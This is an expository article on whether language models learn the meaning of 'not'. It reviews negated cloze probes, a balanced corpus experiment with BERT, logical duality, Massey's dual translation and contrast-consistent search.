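# Training language models on statements and their negations as a test of logical learning

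## Negation, implicature and learning from text

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to predict text. After training, it can complete sentences and answer questions about much of what that writing covered. It is open to dispute whether the model has learned what the sentences imply or only which words tend to occur together. The two are hard to tell apart in ordinary use, because a model that has learned enough word patterns gives the right answer most of the time. A few experiments try to distinguish them by training models on statements together with their negations, or on a body of text and an opposed version of it.

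### Learning by predicting tokens

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given "so long and thanks for", the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. In their example, "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words, though most English tokens correspond roughly to words. The model is a neural network, a long series of calculations whose results depend on numbers called parameters or weights. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them.

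During training, a program runs the model over a passage, checks how much probability the model gave to the actual next token at each position, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability. With the figures above, it is about 0.82 if the next word was "all" and about 2.5 if it was "that". Training consists only of repeating this step over billions or trillions of tokens. Nothing in it checks whether a sentence is true or whether it agrees with another sentence ten thousand pages earlier. If a model ends up treating two sentences as incompatible, it does so because this helped with prediction.

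A model that works from left to right in this way is autoregressive. It gives a whole sentence a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it:

p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Most language models in use today are trained to predict the next word from the text before it. In masked training, which Jurafsky and Martin treat separately, the program hides a word in a passage and the model predicts it from the text on both sides. The best-known masked model is BERT, which Google released in 2018. Many of the early experiments on negation used it.

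The direction of prediction matters for a word like "not". In "Paris is not the capital of Spain", an autoregressive model has to predict "not" from "Paris is", where hundreds of other words would do as well, so it learns very little geography from that position. Geography becomes relevant only at the last word, where almost any country except France would make the sentence true. A masked model with "not" hidden can also use "the capital of Spain". Both "not" and "now" would be grammatical in the blank, and only a fact about Spain favours one over the other.

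To explain why predicting words should teach a model anything about meaning, Jurafsky and Martin start from the distributional hypothesis, the 1950s theory that people can learn some aspects of a word's meaning from the words around it. Someone who has never met the word "difficult" but finds it next to "decision" and "steep hill", where "hard" also turns up, can work out that the two mean something similar. Similarly, a model trained to predict the word after "with roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by" can predict better if it learns that these are flowers. The idea works well for words like "rose" but much less well for "not".

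### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the prompt

Pretraining is the long first round of training on general text. When researchers pretrain a model on a corpus they built themselves, they know all the text it has been trained on. Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on new text, usually far less of it, and changes the same weights. Researchers can also put text in the prompt, or "in context", which leaves the weights unchanged and affects only the predictions that follow the text. A model also answers questions in a prompt by predicting tokens. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" is a likely continuation, and after "Charles", so is "Darwin".

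Laverghetta and Licato (2022), in *Developmental Negation Processing in Transformer Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT and several related masked models on about 730,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. They excluded every question containing a negation word, so that any ability to handle negation had to come from pretraining. They then fine-tuned the models further on one type of everyday negation at a time, such as statements of ignorance ("I don't know why") or inability ("I could not"). Most of the models improved on the type they were trained on but hardly at all on the others. The exception was BabyBERTa, which was pretrained on only 5 million tokens of the sort of language young children hear. The models are old and small, and the experiment did not control how much of each type the pretraining text contained, a control that Laverghetta and Licato recommend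 for later work.

Fine-tuning and prompting also give different results on the same material. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) compared the two on simple syllogisms, arguments in which a conclusion follows from two premises. The model scored at chance before any exposure, so the material was new to it. Fine-tuning raised its score somewhat above chance, and putting the same statements in the prompt raised it much more. A model can therefore draw an inference from statements in its prompt but fail to draw it from statements it was trained on. Tests of what a model learns from training have to keep the original statements out of the prompt.

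### Negation and what follows from a sentence

A proposition is the true or false claim that a sentence expresses. "It is raining" and the German "Es regnet" are different sentences that express the same proposition. In logic, negation reverses a proposition's truth value. If "the shop is open" is true, "the shop is not open" is false, and vice versa.

Only some opposites are negations in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) distinguishes contradictory opposites, of which exactly one is true, from contrary opposites, which cannot both be true but can both be false. "Ann is tall" and "Ann is not tall" are contradictories. "Ann is tall" and "Ann is short" are contraries, since Ann may be of average height. So "short" implies "not tall", but not the reverse. Some contraries have no middle case, as with whole numbers, which are even if they are not odd. A learner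 can therefore replace "not odd" with "even" without error, but it will make mistakes if it replaces "not good" with "bad", since something can be neither.

The position of "not" also matters. "Some pleasure is good" and "some pleasure is not good" can both be true, so the second does not negate the first. The negation of "all pleasure is good" is "some pleasure is not good", which changes "all" to "some" as well as adding "not". "Everybody didn't leave" can mean that nobody left or that not everybody did. A script that builds a negated corpus by inserting "not" after each verb will therefore produce a fair number of sentences that do not negate the originals.

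One sentence entails another when the second is true in every situation in which the first is. "Ann bought a red bicycle" entails "Ann bought a bicycle". Negating both sentences reverses the entailment. "Ann did not buy a bicycle" entails "Ann did not buy a red bicycle", but the second does not entail the first, because she might have bought a blue one. This is called contraposition, and it holds in general: if A entails B, then not-B entails not-A. In an everyday example, "if it is Sunday, the bank is closed" implies that if the bank is not closed, it is not Sunday. It does not imply that if the bank is closed, it is Sunday, because the bank also closes on public holidays.

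### What speakers convey beyond the sentence

People often communicate things that their sentences do not entail. The philosopher H. P. Grice coined the word implicature for what a speaker means by saying something else. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to a party, and she replies that she has to work. She means that she is not going, though her sentence does not mean that. Other implicatures are associated with particular words, such as "some". A speaker who says "some athletes smoke" ordinarily suggests that not all athletes do. Her sentence does not entail this, since she can add "indeed, all do" without contradiction. If she was asked whether all athletes smoke and gave the same answer, she would probably mean that she does not know about the rest.

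Implicature also affects negation. Logically, someone who is "not happy" may be neither happy nor unhappy. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that listeners tend to interpret "not happy" as "rather unhappy", whereas they don't strengthen "not sad" in the same way. A model that treats "not happy" as nearly the same as "unhappy" therefore makes a logical error but follows common usage. Scoring its answer as simply wrong would be unfair, so anyone designing a test with such adjectives has to decide in advance whether it measures logic or usage.

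Speakers' habits also determine which negations get written down. "Paris isn't the capital of Spain" is true but much less informative than "Paris is the capital of France", and people mostly deny things that somebody has claimed or might well believe. If a man says unprompted that his wife is not pregnant, his listeners will wonder why the question came up. Nora Kassner, who tested early models on negation, made a related point in Quanta Magazine's *Chatbots Don't Know What Stuff Isn't* (2023). Someone who gives their date of birth has ruled out every other date, and nobody goes on to list them. Ordinary text therefore contains relatively few negated sentences, and those it does contain disproportionately deny plausible things. A model could reasonably learn from that sample that "X is not Y" is a sign that X has something to do with Y.

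Presupposition is what a sentence takes for granted. "She has stopped smoking" conveys that she used to smoke and that she does not smoke now. The linguist Mayr (2016) uses a sentence of this kind to show that the two behave differently under negation. "She has not stopped smoking" drops the claim that she no longer smokes and keeps the claim that she once did. A speaker can still get out of it ("she hasn't stopped smoking, she never smoked"), but that takes an explicit denial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) sorts the inferences by two tests, which look like this for the examples above:

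| Inference | Example | Survives "not"? | Can the speaker take it back when the sentence has no "not"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "She has stopped smoking", so she does not smoke now | No | No |
| Presupposition | "She has stopped smoking", so she used to smoke | Usually | No |
| Implicature | "Some athletes smoke", so not all of them do | No | Yes |

Negating every sentence of a training document does not reverse everything the document conveys. For example, "She stopped smoking" and its negation, "She did not stop smoking", both convey that she used to smoke.

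### What a correct completion leaves open

Suppose a model continues "Paris is the capital of" with "France". It may have memorized the string after seeing it thousands of times. Or it may have stored an association between "Paris", "capital" and "France", in which case it can handle a reworded prompt. It may also have learned the fact and what follows from it, such as that Lyon is not the capital of France, that an embassy to France will probably be in Paris, and that anyone who calls Paris the capital of Spain is mistaken. The completion is the same in each case, so asking more questions of the same form cannot distinguish them.

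Rewording a question helps to rule out a memorized string, but it is a weak test of anything more, because a paraphrase keeps both the key words and the answer. Negation keeps the key words but changes the answer. Adding "not" to "Paris is the capital of" turns "France" from the only correct continuation into the one country that makes the sentence false. A learner that relies on which words occur together is unlikely to change its answer, whereas one that has learned both the fact and the effect of "not" must change it.

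According to Quanta Magazine, Kassner and Schütze tested BERT, an early masked language model, and two other models in 2019 and found that they behaved as if "not" were invisible. When Allyson Ettinger, a computational linguist, asked BERT to complete "A robin is not a", it offered "robin" and "bird". She attributed the mistake to how often those two words occur together. Laverghetta and Licato cite an older argument by Kruszewski and colleagues that the distributional hypothesis helps little with negation because a predicate often appears in very similar contexts whether or not it is negated. For example, reviews discuss the acting both in films that were good and in films that were not good.

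Quanta Magazine's conclusion that a model cannot learn "not" from statistical weights at all seems too strong. The argument works against a system that only counts which words occur near each other, but a modern language model predicts each token from the whole sequence before it, including where "not" appears. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, "The room wasn't just big it was" calls for "enormous" because of "wasn't just". So prediction sometimes rewards a model for getting a negation right. How often this happens, and whether what the model learns carries over to new sentences, are empirical questions.

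Newer chatbots do not settle the question either. The same magazine reported that Myeongjun Jang and Thomas Lukasiewicz found ChatGPT better at negation than earlier models, and that Jang credited the human feedback in its training. If he is right, the improvement is weak evidence of what a model learns from text alone. Also, nobody outside the company behind a commercial model can check whether a given negated sentence was in the training data.

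A model can also pass a seemingly demanding test of logic by association. A model trained on "all X include Y" and "all Y include Z" may produce "all X include Z" simply because the words chain together. That conclusion is valid, but the words would chain together just as well if every "all" were replaced with "some", and then the conclusion would not follow. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, a 2025 comparison of fine-tuning and prompting, suggests that such association may be why fine-tuning beat chance on the syllogisms at all.

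Researchers can avoid these problems by controlling the training text and then asking about things it did not contain. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) did this for facts about relations between entities, with separate questions for what a model had memorised and for what followed logically. With enough training data that reflected the logic of the relations, the models applied that logic to new entities. Performance rose abruptly from zero to nearly perfect as the data increased, even in models with only two or three layers. A null result from a small training set is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot learn a rule, since the same model might have learned it from more text.

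## How the test works and what each result would mean

Researchers can build the test in three ways. In the consistent-pair design, the training text contains pairs of affirmative and negated sentences that are true together, such as "Ada is tall" and "Ada is not short". The researchers hold out one sentence from some of the pairs and check whether the model can supply it. In the contradictory-pair design, a single training text contains both "Ada is tall" and "Ada is not tall". In the two-model design, one model trains on the original text, and another model of the same kind trains on the negated counterpart, which replaces each statement with its negation. Both models then answer the same questions.

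Consistent pairs are the easiest to interpret, because each held-out statement follows from one in the training text and so has a right answer. Kassner and Schütze (2019) trained BERT from scratch on a corpus of this kind in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*. The model memorised the sentences it saw but mostly failed on the held-out ones.

Even a perfect learner can't tell from contradictory pairs whether Ada is tall. If the two sentences are equally common, the best prediction after "Ada is" splits the probability evenly between "tall" and "not". A model will learn this split whether or not it treats the sentences as incompatible. It might well produce the same split for someone it had never read about, if half the people in the text are tall. Simons (2002), in *Negation, Duality and Opacity*, lists four positions a person can take towards a proposition: believing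 it, disbelieving it, doing neither, and doing both. An even split is equally consistent with the last two.

The contradictory-pair design becomes more useful when other text favours one side. Suppose the corpus also mentions that Ada has to duck under doorways. A model that connects these sentences should shift towards "tall". After "Ada is", the probabilities have to add up to one, so "not" falls automatically when "tall" rises, but the shift should also appear in questions with quite different wording. The true statements may also fit a general rule while the false ones are haphazard, which makes the true ones easier to predict. But false statements can be just as regular, as with sums that always come out one too high.

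In the two-model design, models that ignore "not" will give the same answers after training on either text. Models that have learned the logical content will disagree about whatever the text stated directly. Two models with different random starting weights also disagree a little after training on identical text, so researchers should train several copies on each version. The original must also contain some negated sentences. Otherwise, every sentence of the counterpart contains "not", and a model trained on it from scratch has no examples of "is" alone from which to learn that "is not" means the opposite.

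### Four learners in a small village

Consider a corpus about a village where everyone is either tall or short, with nobody in between. It includes these sentences:

- Ada is tall.
- Ben is not short.
- Dan is not tall.
- Eve is not freckled.
- Every guide is tall.

It also has complete, consistent pairs of statements about fifty other villagers ("Cleo is tall", "Cleo is not short"), statements about which of them are freckled, and enough answered questions to teach a learner how "yes" and "no" work.

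The string learner stores sentences and can only repeat them. The co-occurrence learner records which words appear in the same sentence and skips "not", so "Ben is not short" leads it to predict "Ben is short". The antonym learner has learned from the fifty pairs that "is tall" goes with "is not short" and "is short" with "is not tall", so it gives the opposite word after "not". The negation learner has learned that "not" makes a true sentence false and a false one true, wherever it appears.

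| Question | Right answer | String learner | Co-occurrence learner | Antonym learner | Negation learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained string: "Ada is [tall/short]" | tall | tall | tall | tall | tall |
| "Ada is not [tall/short]" | short | guesses | tall | short | short |
| Double negation: "It is not true that Ada is not [tall/short]" | tall | guesses | tall | short | tall |
| No antonym: "Is Eve freckled?" | no | guesses | yes | guesses | no |
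| Contrapositive: "Is Dan a guide?" | no | guesses | yes | guesses | no |

If every guide is tall, then Dan, who is not tall, is not a guide. The co-occurrence learner connects Dan with "tall" and "tall" with guides, so it wrongly concludes that Dan is a guide. The antonym learner can infer that Dan is short, but has nothing that connects being short with not being a guide. It has a similar problem with Eve, since English has no ordinary adjective for a person without freckles.

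A total score would hide most of these differences. The string learner and the antonym learner both average three out of five, although only the antonym learner has learned anything about "not". The co-occurrence learner ignores "not", and it gets the double negation right only because the two negations cancel. A double negation therefore helps distinguish the antonym learner from the negation learner, but it can't detect a model that ignores "not".

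Real models have looked like the co-occurrence learner. When Kassner and Schütze asked the larger version of BERT to complete "Birds can" and "Birds cannot", its first choice both times was "fly". Other models have made a mistake closer to the opposite. Laverghetta and Licato cite two studies in which models often changed their answers when researchers inserted or removed a negation that didn't affect the right answer. A model that switches its answer whenever a sentence contains "not" would do well on "Ada is not [blank]". To detect such a model, the test needs sentences such as "Ada, who is not a guide, is [blank]", where the answer is still "tall".

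The contrapositive also needs a control, because it requires the model to combine two trained sentences, which is difficult even without negation. If the corpus also contains "Gil is a guide", researchers can ask the model whether Gil is tall. If it fails on both Gil and Dan, it has trouble combining facts, so its failure on Dan is not evidence about how it handles "not".

### How much a denial tells the reader

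Negating a sentence usually changes how much information it carries. Suppose a country's capital is one of 100 cities, all equally likely. The information a statement adds, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities before it divided by the number after it. Naming the capital leaves one possibility, which gives log₂(100/1) = 6.64 bits. Ruling out one city leaves 99, which gives log₂(100/99) = 0.0145 bits. The affirmative sentence therefore carries about 458 times as much information as its negation.

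Ninety-nine denials together identify the capital and provide the full 6.64 bits, but the first fifty provide only one bit in total, as much as the last one provides alone. *Negative Statements Considered Useful* (2020), which looks for negative facts worth adding to databases, notes that the supply of true ones is close to infinite. For example, Einstein did not study at a university in Armenia, or Brazil, or Denmark, and so on.

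A negated statement can carry far less information than the original, and this can ruin a two-model experiment. Suppose the original text is an atlas, so the counterpart contains "The capital of France is not Paris". If there were 100 candidate cities, a model that took this sentence literally would still have 99 to choose from and could only guess. It would score badly even if it understood "not" perfectly. If it answered "Paris", the researchers could not tell whether it had ignored "not" or had exploited the fact that every sentence in the counterpart negates a true one. Taken literally, each sentence gives 0.0145 bits of information about the capital, but anyone who knows how the researchers produced it can recover all 6.64 bits.

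Scoring is also awkward. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) describes a test in which the model fills a blank in a negated sentence and any word except the original answer counts as correct, so even "carrot" would pass. Kassner and Schütze considered some odd-looking completions appropriate. The most likely words after "The capital of X is not" were "listed", "known" and "mentioned", and sentences like that are more common than ones denying that a particular city is the capital.

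Attributes with two values avoid most of these problems. If half the villagers are tall, "Ben is tall" and "Ben is not short" each carry one bit, and "Ben is not [tall/short]" has exactly one right answer. With three equally likely values, an affirmative statement carries 1.58 bits and a negated one only 0.58. The two values also need to be about equally common. If one villager in ten has freckles, "Eve is freckled" carries 3.32 bits and "Eve is not freckled" only 0.15.

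The drawback of two-valued attributes with antonyms is that a model can replace every negated adjective with its antonym and never be wrong. The fairest attribute is therefore one that half the villagers have and that has no word for its absence. If half of them are freckled, "Eve is freckled" and "Eve is not freckled" each carry one bit of information, and a model cannot handle the second by swapping adjectives.

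### Scope, presupposition and rarity

Inserting "not" can make a sentence ambiguous, as in "everybody didn't leave", and this makes the comparison in the two-model design unreliable. If six out of ten guides are tall, "all the guides are tall" is false, and so is "all the guides are not tall" when it means that none are. Two models trained on these sentences would not be learning opposite claims, and both could reasonably give the same answer when asked whether some guides are tall.

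Verbs such as "believe" cause a similar problem. As Simons points out, an agnostic doesn't believe there is a God, whereas an atheist believes there isn't. Likewise, the negation of "Ada believes that it will rain" is "Ada does not believe that it will rain", not "Ada believes that it will not rain". Researchers can avoid both problems by using sentences about one named person with no verb of belief, or by putting "it is not the case that" in front of the whole sentence, which is clumsy but leaves no doubt about what is negated.

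Even a correct negation keeps the original sentence's subject and presuppositions. In *Truth and God* (2013, first published in 1982), the philosopher Geach observes that names keep their reference in a negated sentence, so "Ada is not tall" is still about Ada. Descriptions are more complicated. "The mayor is tall" can be spelled out as "the village has exactly one mayor, and that person is tall". Its strict negation is "if the village has exactly one mayor, that person is not tall", which would be true of a village with no mayor. In conversation, though, "the mayor is not tall" suggests that there is a mayor. According to Geach, this difference stops mattering once it is certain that exactly one person fits the description. The corpus should therefore state separately that the village has exactly one mayor.

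Models trained on the original and its negated counterpart should therefore agree on many questions. Before training, researchers need to sort their questions by whether the answers should change or stay the same. Otherwise they may mistake correct agreement for a failure to learn the negation.

Negation is rare in ordinary text, which makes failures harder to interpret. Kassner and Schütze suspected that this rarity explained the poor results they got from already trained models. In *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022) examined eight collections of text made for six tasks and found that negation was even rarer in them than in general English. A model could often ignore the negations that were there and still answer correctly. Models trained on these collections did substantially worse on examples with negation, especially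 when the negation affected the answer, perhaps because training had seldom penalised them for ignoring it.

Training from scratch lets researchers include as many negated sentences as they like. But success on a corpus where half the sentences contain "not" shows only that a model can learn negation under favourable conditions, not that the same model would learn it from books and web pages.

### Duality

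Even with all of this under control, a model trained only on text may be unable to tell the original from its negated counterpart because of a symmetry that logicians call duality. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Duality in Logic and Language*, "A and B" is equivalent to "not (not-A or not-B)". An "and" sentence is true only when both parts are true, and an "or" sentence is false only when both parts are false, so swapping true and false throughout turns "and" into "or".

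Geach illustrates this with an imaginary language called Unglish. Its sentences look exactly like English ones, but each means the contradictory of its English twin. In Unglish, "It is raining" means that it is not raining. An English–Unglish dictionary would contain these entries:

| English | Unglish |
|---|---|
| and | or |
| every | some |
| necessarily | possibly |
| galloped | did not gallop |
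| not | not |
| Ada | Ada |

Translating "Every horse galloped" with this dictionary produces its contradictory, "Some horse did not gallop", as it should. Simons's rule for translating words such as "and" and "not" is to negate the sentences that the word applies to, apply the word, and negate the result. For "and", this gives "not (not-A and not-B)", which is equivalent to "A or B". For "not", it gives "not not not-A", which is equivalent to "not-A", so "not" translates as itself.

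In the village, "not tall" means "short", so a sentence can be negated with a fixed set of word swaps. The negation of "Ada is tall and Ben is short" is "Ada is short or Ben is tall", which exchanges "tall" with "short" and replaces "and" with "or". Similarly, "Every guide is tall" becomes "Some guide is short". Making these swaps throughout a corpus preserves the patterns among the words. A model with random starting weights has no information about which string means "and", so it should learn both corpora equally easily, and nothing in its training would indicate which one describes the real village.

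Someone who already knows what "and" and "or" mean is in a better position. Suppose the original contains these two sentences:

- Ada is tall or Ben is short.
- Ada is tall or Ben is tall.

The statements "Ada is tall or Ben is short" and "Ada is tall or Ben is tall" are both true if Ada is tall. Their negations, "Ada is short and Ben is tall" and "Ada is short and Ben is short", contradict each other about Ben. So negating every statement in a consistent text can produce an inconsistent one, and a pretrained model could in principle detect this during fine-tuning. A model trained from scratch on the negated text could take "and" to mean what English speakers mean by "or", which would remove the contradiction. Training from scratch lets researchers control what the model has read, but it also removes the knowledge that might help the model tell the two texts apart.

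The symmetry is less exact in ordinary English. By Simons's rule, the dual of "if A, then B" is "B and not A", and English has no everyday connective for that. Most adjectives have no perfect opposite, so their negations need an extra word. A model might find one version slightly easier to learn for reasons like these, but that wouldn't show that the version is true.

### Massey's dual translation and the replies

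The philosopher Gerald Massey used duality to develop a thesis of W. V. Quine's about translation between human languages. Darmstadter's *Indeterminacy of Translation and Indeterminacy of Belief* summarises the thesis as the claim that any two languages have several equally legitimate systems of translation between them, and that these may give the same sentence translations that differ in truth value.

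*Indeterminacy and Assertion* sets out the version that Massey published in 1992. He translates a simplified, logic-like form of English in two ways. One translation leaves every sentence as it is. The other replaces each expression with its dual, so that "All rabbits are vegetarians" becomes "Some rabbits are non-vegetarians". This would seem to make the speakers wrong about nearly everything, so on the dual translation Massey also treats their apparent assertions as denials. Denying that some rabbits are non-vegetarians commits a speaker to the same view as asserting that all rabbits are vegetarians, so both translations fit everything the speakers say.

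Massey's translations had been controversial for a decade by then. Kirk attacked them in *On three alleged rivals to homophonic translation* (1982), and Massey replied in the same volume of the journal with *Bizarre translation defended* (1982). Hitchcock sided with Massey against Kirk's objections in *Massey and Kirk on the Indeterminacy of Translation* (1992). *Permutation or Translation* (1995) argued that Quine's own book contains two very different versions of the thesis, so critics and defenders need to specify which one they mean.

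*Indeterminacy and Assertion* rejects the dual translation with an analogy to chess. An observer could say that two chess players are playing "anti-chess", in which the checkmated player wins, and that both are trying to lose. This description would fit every move. But winning a game is whatever its players try to do, so "trying to lose at anti-chess" is not a different activity from trying to win at chess. On this view, people likewise understand truth through the practice of asserting things, and there is no prior notion of truth that would leave open whether a whole community has been denying things all along.

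One of Massey's real examples was a friend of the philosopher John Searle who thought "hoi polloi" meant the elite and that other people used it ironically. Nobody noticed the mistake. The reply is that somebody would have noticed eventually, because a person who means a sentence literally will defend it when challenged, whereas an ironist will usually say that the listener misunderstood.

His other example was Upside-Down Walbiri, a form of speech that boys in central Australia learn during initiation. Massey claimed that it follows the dual translation. *Indeterminacy and Assertion* checked the 1971 study he cited and found almost no support for this. Speakers replace words with related ones, such as the name of one large kangaroo-like animal with the name of another, but the study contains no evidence that they swap "and" with "or", or assertion with denial. If they did swap everything,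 the result would be indistinguishable from ordinary Walbiri, so there would be little point in having it.

Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose *Tractatus* gave Geach the idea for Unglish, had already asked whether people could communicate with false propositions if everyone knew they were meant to be false. In the translation on the blog page *proposition can be true or false only* (2008), he answers no, because if people say "p" to mean that p is not the case, and p is not the case, what they say is true.

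These replies work reasonably well for people, who act on what they say and defend it when challenged. They help less with a model that learns only from text. Its training data may describe people defending their claims or taking umbrellas when they say it will rain, but those descriptions are sentences too, and a thorough researcher would negate them along with the rest.

The same symmetry affects attempts to find out what a trained model represents as true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which pairs each question with the answer "yes" and with the answer "no" and records the model's internal activity for both. It then searches for a way to convert that activity into a probability that each answer is true. The two probabilities must add up to one and must not both be close to a half. Swapping them, for example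 from 0.9 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no" to 0.1 for "yes" and 0.9 for "no", still meets both conditions.

The search can therefore separate the two sides without establishing which one is true. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) explains that the original method uses known answers to decide. If the probabilities agree with more than half of those answers, the method keeps the labels as they are, and otherwise it swaps "true" and "false". This choice requires one bit of information from outside the search. In an experiment with a text and its negation, the researchers have that bit because they know which text they negated, but a model trained from scratch on either text does not.

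## Training from scratch on equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences

Kassner and Schütze ran the closest early version of the consistent-pair design to find out why models trained on ordinary text tended to ignore "not". They suspected that negation was too rare in such text, so they trained a model on text in which half the sentences were negated.

### Negated cloze questions

The failure showed up when Kassner and Schütze tested models' factual knowledge using LAMA, an existing collection of facts written as cloze questions, such as "The theory of relativity was developed by [blank]". They added a negation to each question they used, which gave them 42,867 pairs on topics such as birthplaces, company owners and everyday objects. They gave both versions to five models, including two sizes of BERT, and treated overlap between the answers as a sign that a model had not handled the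 negation.

BERT did better than the other models but still badly. On the largest set, about 20,000 questions drawn from Wikidata, the larger BERT gave the same first answer with and without "not" 45% of the time, compared with 89% for one version of ELMo, a slightly older model. BERT completed both "Platonism is named after" and "Platonism is not named after" with "Plato", and it was more confident with the "not". If the logarithms in the paper are natural, the probability of "Plato" rose from about 22% to 79%. Adding a negation usually lowered a completion's probability a little, but no cut-off separated the true completions from the false ones. BERT also got some pairs right, such as that Lexus is owned by Toyota and is not owned by Ferrari.

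Low overlap is not evidence of success, though. On birth dates, the larger BERT almost never repeated its first answer when the question was negated, but its new answers were often nonsense, probably because people rarely write that somebody was not born in a given year.

Kassner and Schütze also compared how each model ranked possible answers to a question and to its negation, and the two rankings were usually very similar. A reviewer wondered whether this meant much, since any two questions about birthplaces call for place names. So they also compared pairs such as "Einstein born in [blank]" and "Newton born in [blank]". For most types of question, swapping the subject in this way changed BERT's rankings significantly more than adding "not" did.

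It is still hard to tell from these questions what the models had learned about "not". People mostly deny plausible things, so a writer who begins "Birds cannot" is probably more likely to continue with "fly", perhaps in a story about a storm, than with "photosynthesise". A model could therefore predict "fly" either because it ignores "not" or because it imitates its training text well. By building their own corpus, Kassner and Schütze could make negated sentences common and ensure they were all true.

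### The balanced corpus

The corpus has 200 subjects, in ten groups of 20, and 20 adjectives, which form ten pairs of antonyms such as "good" and "bad". Members of a group share adjectives. If a group is good, then "x is good" and "x is not bad" are true for every member x. For 70% of the subjects, the training text contains all the true sentences of both kinds. For the others, it contains only the affirmative sentences or only the negated ones, and the model is tested on the missing sentences.

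Kassner and Schütze do not give the number of sentences, but they mention that half the adjectives hold in each case. If every subject has one adjective from each pair, there are 4,000 true sentences, 3,400 for training and 600 for testing. They trained BERT-base, which normally has about 110 million parameters, from scratch for 2,000 passes through a file that repeated these sentences many times. They then tested it on completing "x is [blank]" and "x is not [blank]". Separately, they fine-tuned BERT to label whole sentences as true or false.

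| Task | Trained sentences | Held-out sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in the adjective | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Label the sentence true or false | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The scores were the same for affirmative and negated sentences.

### What the held-out score means

It is hard to tell how bad a score of 0.2 is because the paper never defines a correct completion. If a subject has ten adjectives, "x is [blank]" has ten right answers. If the scoring rule accepted only one particular adjective, even a perfect memoriser would score about 0.1, so the 0.9 on trained sentences rules it out. The most natural rule accepts any adjective that makes the sentence true, and a model that picked adjectives at random would then score 0.5.

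The appendix fits this rule, describing held-out accuracy as stagnating around 0.5, which is no better than guessing because half the adjectives hold. The main results give 0.2, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. Kassner's (2025) dissertation, *Consistency and Completeness of Knowledge Acquired by Language Models*, reprinted the results with the 0.2 unchanged.

A score of 0.5 would suggest that the model was guessing which adjectives belonged in the held-out sentences. A score of 0.2 under the same rule would mean that it did worse than guessing, as one would expect if it sometimes ignored "not". After training on "Ada is good", a model that always ignored "not" would complete "Ada is not [blank]" with "good", and it would get every held-out question wrong. A model that ignored "not" 60% of the time and guessed otherwise would score 0.2.

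If a stricter rule required the model's ten most likely words to be exactly the ten right ones, guessing would succeed about once in 185,000 attempts, and a score of 0.2 would be a modest achievement. The only safe conclusion is that the model did far worse on held-out sentences than on trained ones.

The model scored 0.9 on trained sentences. A model that ignored "not" would associate most subjects with both "good" and "bad", and would score only about 0.6 on the same sentences under the natural rule. So the model did use "not", at least to recall which adjectives had followed it for a particular subject, as the string learner did in the village example.

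Kassner and Schütze attribute the failure to the way such models predict, which is to fill a blank by analogy with similar sentences from training. Suppose the corpus contains "Ada is good" but none of Ada's negated sentences, and the question is "Ada is not [blank]". Several trained sentences differ from it by a single word:

- "Ada is good" suggests "good", which is wrong.
- "Ben is not bad" suggests "bad", which is right, because Ben is in Ada's group.
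- "Cleo is not good" suggests "good", which is wrong, because Cleo is in another group.

The model could have found the right answer without learning much about negation. It could have matched Ada's affirmative sentences to Ben's and copied Ben's negated ones. Or it could have learned, from the 140 subjects with complete sets of sentences, that "is good" goes with "is not bad". The antonym learner, which learns only this second pattern, would get a perfect score here. A high score would therefore have been weak evidence that BERT had learned what "not" means. The low score is more informative, because the model apparently didn't use either shortcut reliably.

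Kassner and Schütze reject overfitting as the explanation because held-out accuracy stayed roughly level during training. This makes it unlikely that the model learned the pattern early and then lost it. The model may still have memorised sentences from the start, so that training did little to push it towards learning a pattern.

### Labels and prediction

The perfect score after fine-tuning shows that the network can represent the distinction and that labelled examples are enough to teach it. Kassner and Schütze conclude that BERT learns negation easily with supervision but fails without it. This describes their results fairly, but the results don't show that prediction alone can never teach a model negation.

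The labelling and prediction tasks differ in more than the labels. The false sentences in the labelling task are true sentences with "not" inserted or removed. "Ada is good" is labelled "true" and "Ada is not good" is labelled "false", so a model that ignores "not" cannot get both right. The text for the prediction task contains only true sentences, and nothing in it marks "Ada is not good" as a mistake. The model also chooses between two answers in the labelling task, instead of among twenty adjectives.

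The paper also leaves unclear whether the fine-tuned model started from the balanced corpus or from Google's released version of BERT. The released version was trained on Wikipedia and a large collection of books, so it might already have learned that "good" and "bad" are opposites.

The small corpus is another reason for caution. A network with tens of millions of parameters can easily memorise each of 3,400 short sentences. With thousands of subjects instead of 200, learning the pattern might have been easier than memorising every case, and the 2026 study of relations between entities did find that performance on new cases jumped once there was enough data. *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners over Knowledge?* (Kassner, Krojer and Schütze, 2020) tested six logical rules, including negation, using a much smaller network to suit its small corpora.

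The masked objective probably explains less. BERT's standard training selects 15% of the tokens for prediction, so the adjective is the target only about one time in seven. The model also learns little when "not" is hidden, because no other word in this corpus can fill the blank in "Ada is [blank] bad". An autoregressive model would be trained to predict the adjective in every sentence. But the adjective comes last, so the model would predict it from the same words as BERT and could memorise them just as easily.

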